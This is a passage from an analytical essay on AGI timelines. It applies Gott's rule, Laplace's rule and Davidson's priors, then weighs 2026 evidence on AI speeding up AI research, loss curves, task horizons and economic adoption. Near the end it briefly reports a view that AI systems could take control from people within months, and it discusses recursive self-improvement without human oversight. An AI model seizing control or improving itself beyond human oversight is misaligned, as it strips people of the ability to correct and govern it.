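which is 12.5% for the next ten years and 51% for the years up to 2100.

Gott's rule assumes that we observe the search for AGI at a random moment, which holds only loosely because far more people ask when AGI will arrive now than did in 1976. If interest keeps growing until the search ends, most of the people who ever ask will live near the end, and the 12.5% estimate is too low. But searches also end when people give up, and the rule doesn't distinguish that from success.

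Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to decisive events, gives nearly the same answer without assuming a random moment. It starts by treating every value of p, the fixed but unknown chance of success in a year, as equally likely. A given p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so a run of failures counts heavily against high values of p. After n failures, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under that density:

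(n + 1) × ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with the integral running from 0 to 1

The chance of one more failure is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2). After that failure, the chance of another is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together for x years, nearly everything cancels:

chance of no success in x years = (n + 1)/(n + x + 1)

chance of success within x years = x/(x + n + 1)

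With 70 failures, this formula gives a 12.3% chance in the next ten years and 51% by 2100. It differs from Gott's rule only by the extra 1 in the denominator, which matters even less if we count months instead of years.

### What should someone have believed in 1956?

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned from yearly reports how much AI research had been done and that nobody had built AGI. Using Laplace's rule in 2020, this person would give a 20% probability to AGI by 2036.

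Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started with a much lower figure. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly trials.

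He therefore kept Laplace's method but made the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year, something the forecaster has to choose. If it is 1/N, then in the version he mainly used, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and

chance of success within x years = x/(x + n + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which has the same effect as applying Gott's rule to a field 299 years older than AI. This choice lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% under Laplace's rule to 4%. After 70 years without AGI, the formula with N = 300 now gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years and a 17% chance by 2100.

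The forecaster must also choose how confident to be in the starting probability, which determines how fast failures lower it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, Davidson's usual setting lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 200, but a forecaster ten times as sure of the starting figure would lower it only to 1 in 110.

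Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 by looking at four groups of comparable cases: ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build, technologies under development in 2020 that might transform society, past technologies that did transform it, and famous mathematical conjectures. His 11 examples from the first group took a median of 75 years. That figure alone would suggest a probability nearer 1 in 75, but a list of completed projects leaves out the ones that scientists are still working on. Davidson considered all these comparisons fairly weak and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

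With a prior like this, seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance of it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they came within a factor of two of the simple model, because nobody knows how many steps are left.

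### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for a field that had a handful of researchers in 1956 and has vastly more now. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI, and each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. These were his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, starting from 1956:

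| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures rise because the inputs were growing so fast that the next 16 years would contain an unusually large share of the trials. Suppose the computation behind the largest system has doubled 60 times since 1956 and will double another 20 times in the next ten years. Gott's rule applied to doublings gives 20/(20 + 60), or 25%, twice the figure for calendar years. If computation stopped growing, the same method would give no chance of success.

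The forecast depends heavily on whether a trial is defined as a percentage increase in total researcher-years or as a single researcher-year. When Davidson used Laplace's rule and counted each researcher-year as a trial, he got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. This implies that he expected about two and a half times as many researcher-years between 2020 and 2036 as in the field's entire history before then. Counting percentage increases seems better if each discovery takes more work than the last.

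Davidson combined the three ways of counting, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100.

Davidson's numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the isolated forecaster he imagines doesn't know what AI systems can do. In 2021 he listed this as a reason to think his near-term figures were too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, the same omission probably makes them too low.

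### From 12.5% to 59%

Suppose we start from Gott's 12.5% for the next ten years and then see evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of AGI arriving in that time. A probability of 12.5% means odds of 1 to 7, so

posterior odds = (1 to 7) × 10 = 10 to 7

or a probability of 59%. Here is the same calculation for other priors and other Bayes factors:

| Prior for the next ten years | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
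|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (Gott's rule) | 30% | 59% | 93% |
| 8% (Davidson's combined figure for 2036) | 21% | 47% | 90% |
| 2.6% (calendar years, starting at 1 in 300) | 7% | 21% | 73% |

The choice of prior matters a good deal when the evidence has a factor of 10, but much less when the factor is 100. To estimate the factor for an observation, we have to imagine a world in which AGI is still decades away and ask how often we would see the same thing there. Excited headlines would be common in such a world, so their factor should be near 1. Anyone who used the third row of Davidson's table has already counted the growth of computation and should not count it again.

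### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The study that has changed the most forecasts this year is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the development of further AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), its researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining data on released and unreleased models, computation and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

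They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Faster growth in computation did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the confidential version.) A model's ability depends on the amount of computation used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If computation grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them requires both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important,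 progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) provide a useful way to judge how strong this evidence is. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid progress. The speed-up they infer from METR's estimate had a probability of less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model less than three months earlier. An observation with a probability of 4% can make a hypothesis at most 25 times more probable, and only if the hypothesis made the observation certain.

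That limit applies to the speed-up itself, but we have only an estimate of it. If METR's method would report a doubling in one out of ten cases where AI was contributing little, the report can't have a Bayes factor above 10. Some error is possible. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

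The size of the update also depends on what a forecaster already believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, updated only slightly because the companies had been describing such a speed-up for some time. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same.) METR's report warrants a smaller update for anyone who had already taken those statements into account.

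### Falling loss and solved problems

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this record and argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models and found that a standard measure of loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

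A post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for part of this. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. A company that catches up all at once will produce a steep line for a while, even if its underlying rate of discovery hasn't changed. The post treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it is right. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The steeper line therefore deserves a smaller factor than its slope suggests, perhaps 2 or 3.

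This year AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These proofs are less open to doubt than an estimated speed-up, because a computer can check every step. It is less clear what they imply for other kinds of work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AGI did not soon follow. The proofs are stronger evidence that AGI is near than the chess match was, because mathematics is a much broader skill than chess and the systems that are good at it also write software. But mathematics and programming both have clear answers, so a system can practise them millions of times and find out at once whether it was right.

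The sceptics' best evidence comes from tasks of other kinds. An earlier study by the research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up at about the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But a fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at each programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe asking AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

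The choice of units is also a problem, as it was with the cube factory. METR's main public figure is modelled on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A ten-point rise at the top of such a scale may represent a different amount of progress from one lower down, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on how the scale was built.

The pieces of evidence also overlap. The same advances in training methods could produce a faster index, a lower loss and better proofs, so we can't multiply three separate factors together. A combined factor of 10 still seems cautious. It means that one in ten worlds where AGI is more than a decade away would, after 70 years of research, contain AI systems that prove famous theorems and noticeably speed up their own development, and the true share is probably lower. With Gott's prior, a factor of 10 makes AGI within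 ten years more likely than not.

Many current forecasts are much bolder. Lifland and colleagues all think AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

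Gott's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 71 that the search for AGI will end within a year. To raise this to 50%, Lifland and colleagues need a Bayes factor of about 70, or about 370 if they start from Davidson's calendar-year prior. General evidence that AI is impressive won't provide a factor that large, because AI would look about as impressive if AGI were five years away. They need evidence specific to 2027, and most of that evidence consists of trends they expect to continue.

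### How long do fast trends last?

The best-known trend is in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, models released since then have shortened the estimated doubling time to three and a half months, or growth by a factor of about ten a year.

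Extrapolating the slower trend has already led to one mistake. In January 2026, Cotra used it to predict a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that even 24 hours looked much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, only two and a half months after the release of one that managed five. The new estimate was very uncertain (95% range: 5 to 66 hours) because METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks.

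We could apply Gott's rule to the trends themselves. The slower one goes back to 2019, so it has an even chance of lasting another seven years, which would lengthen the horizon about 4,000-fold. The faster one began in 2024 and has an even chance of lasting about three more years, enough for a 1,000-fold increase. Anthropic's doubled pace is about a year old, so it has an even chance of lasting another year but only a one-in-four chance of lasting another three.

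These figures should probably be lower for the newest trends, because nobody comes across them at a random moment. People write about a trend once it has become striking, and they often look at the data before choosing to start the trend where the line becomes steep. Some of that steepness usually comes from luck or a single improvement that can't be repeated. For instance, developers have recently spent much more on the second stage of training, and spending that starts from almost nothing can grow extremely fast until it makes up a large part of the budget.

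A trend can also end because growth gets faster, as it did after January. If AI systems do more of the research each year, each improvement could speed up the next. But new ideas become harder to find, and experiments need computers that companies have to build. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is better evidence about 2027 than the age of the trend, because it concerns the causes of progress. However, Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

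A forecast also depends on whether the trend measures the right thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff actually give to AI. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, a projection from benchmark scores implied that the best models in September could handle 26.7-hour tasks, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's own data.

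A gap of that size amounts to a delay of only a few years if both horizons grow at the same rate. Real work would reach 26.7 hours about two years after the benchmarks did if growth were tenfold a year, and about four years after if it were 3.3-fold. Naam's more damaging claim is that the rates differ, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, and some of the failures may have been on tasks that nobody could have done. But if the slow growth continues through 2027, it will be strong evidence against the boldest forecasts.

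### Capable machines in a slow economy

Even if the bold forecasts of AI capability are right, the economy may change more slowly. The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that escapes the usual limits on how technologies spread. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Nor does it mean mundane or predictable, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

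They have held to this view as AI has improved, with one explicit condition. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk from July, that the framework holds unless the pattern breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan expects no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues called AI transformative but expected people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but the clinical trials required before a cure reaches patients still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which of these delays society can safely shorten.

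So far, everyday life fits their account. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks we are less than five years into a revolution that could take a century. Lambert works in AI and doesn't doubt that it is important.

We can put rough numbers on the difference between capability and economic change. The world economy has gone through two revolutions in about 19 doublings. At present growth rates, that history gives a chance of about 4.5% that another will begin in the next ten years, compared with Gott's 12.5% for AGI. Assume that only AGI could cause such a revolution so soon. The two priors are then consistent if AGI has a 36% chance of transforming the economy before the ten years are up. Evidence with a factor of 10 raises the chance of AGI to 59%, and the chance of an economic revolution to

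59% × 36% ≈ 21%

The odds of a revolution have risen less than sixfold, because the same evidence also supports a future in which AGI arrives and the economy hardly changes for years. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably give a figure lower than 36%, and Lifland and colleagues would give a much higher one.

DeBoer's objections since 2024 also mostly concern the economy and daily life. He offered Alexander a bet that the American economy will stay basically normal until February 2029, and he could win it even if Lifland and colleagues are right about what machines will be able to do. If AI able to do all white-collar work exists by the end of 2027, and unemployment and output are still within deBoer's limits fourteen months later, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right about how slowly organisations change. If no such AI exists by then, a win for deBoer will be little evidence for or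 against their view.

AI could cause an economic revolution without being the most influential event in history. Something later might matter more, or, as in the Industrial Revolution, hardly anyone at the time might know how to steer it. Benchmarks and loss curves are almost no help in comparing this century with the twenty-third, so the low priors from MacAskill and Mogensen still mostly apply, unless AI fixes the future so firmly that later generations can't change it.

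Decisions about AI could also become influential before the economy changes. If AI systems take over most AI research in 2027, how a few people choose to train and supervise them could matter enormously while growth and unemployment still look ordinary. This is why Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and why Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Both proposals depend on a substantial chance that such systems are near and could do great harm.
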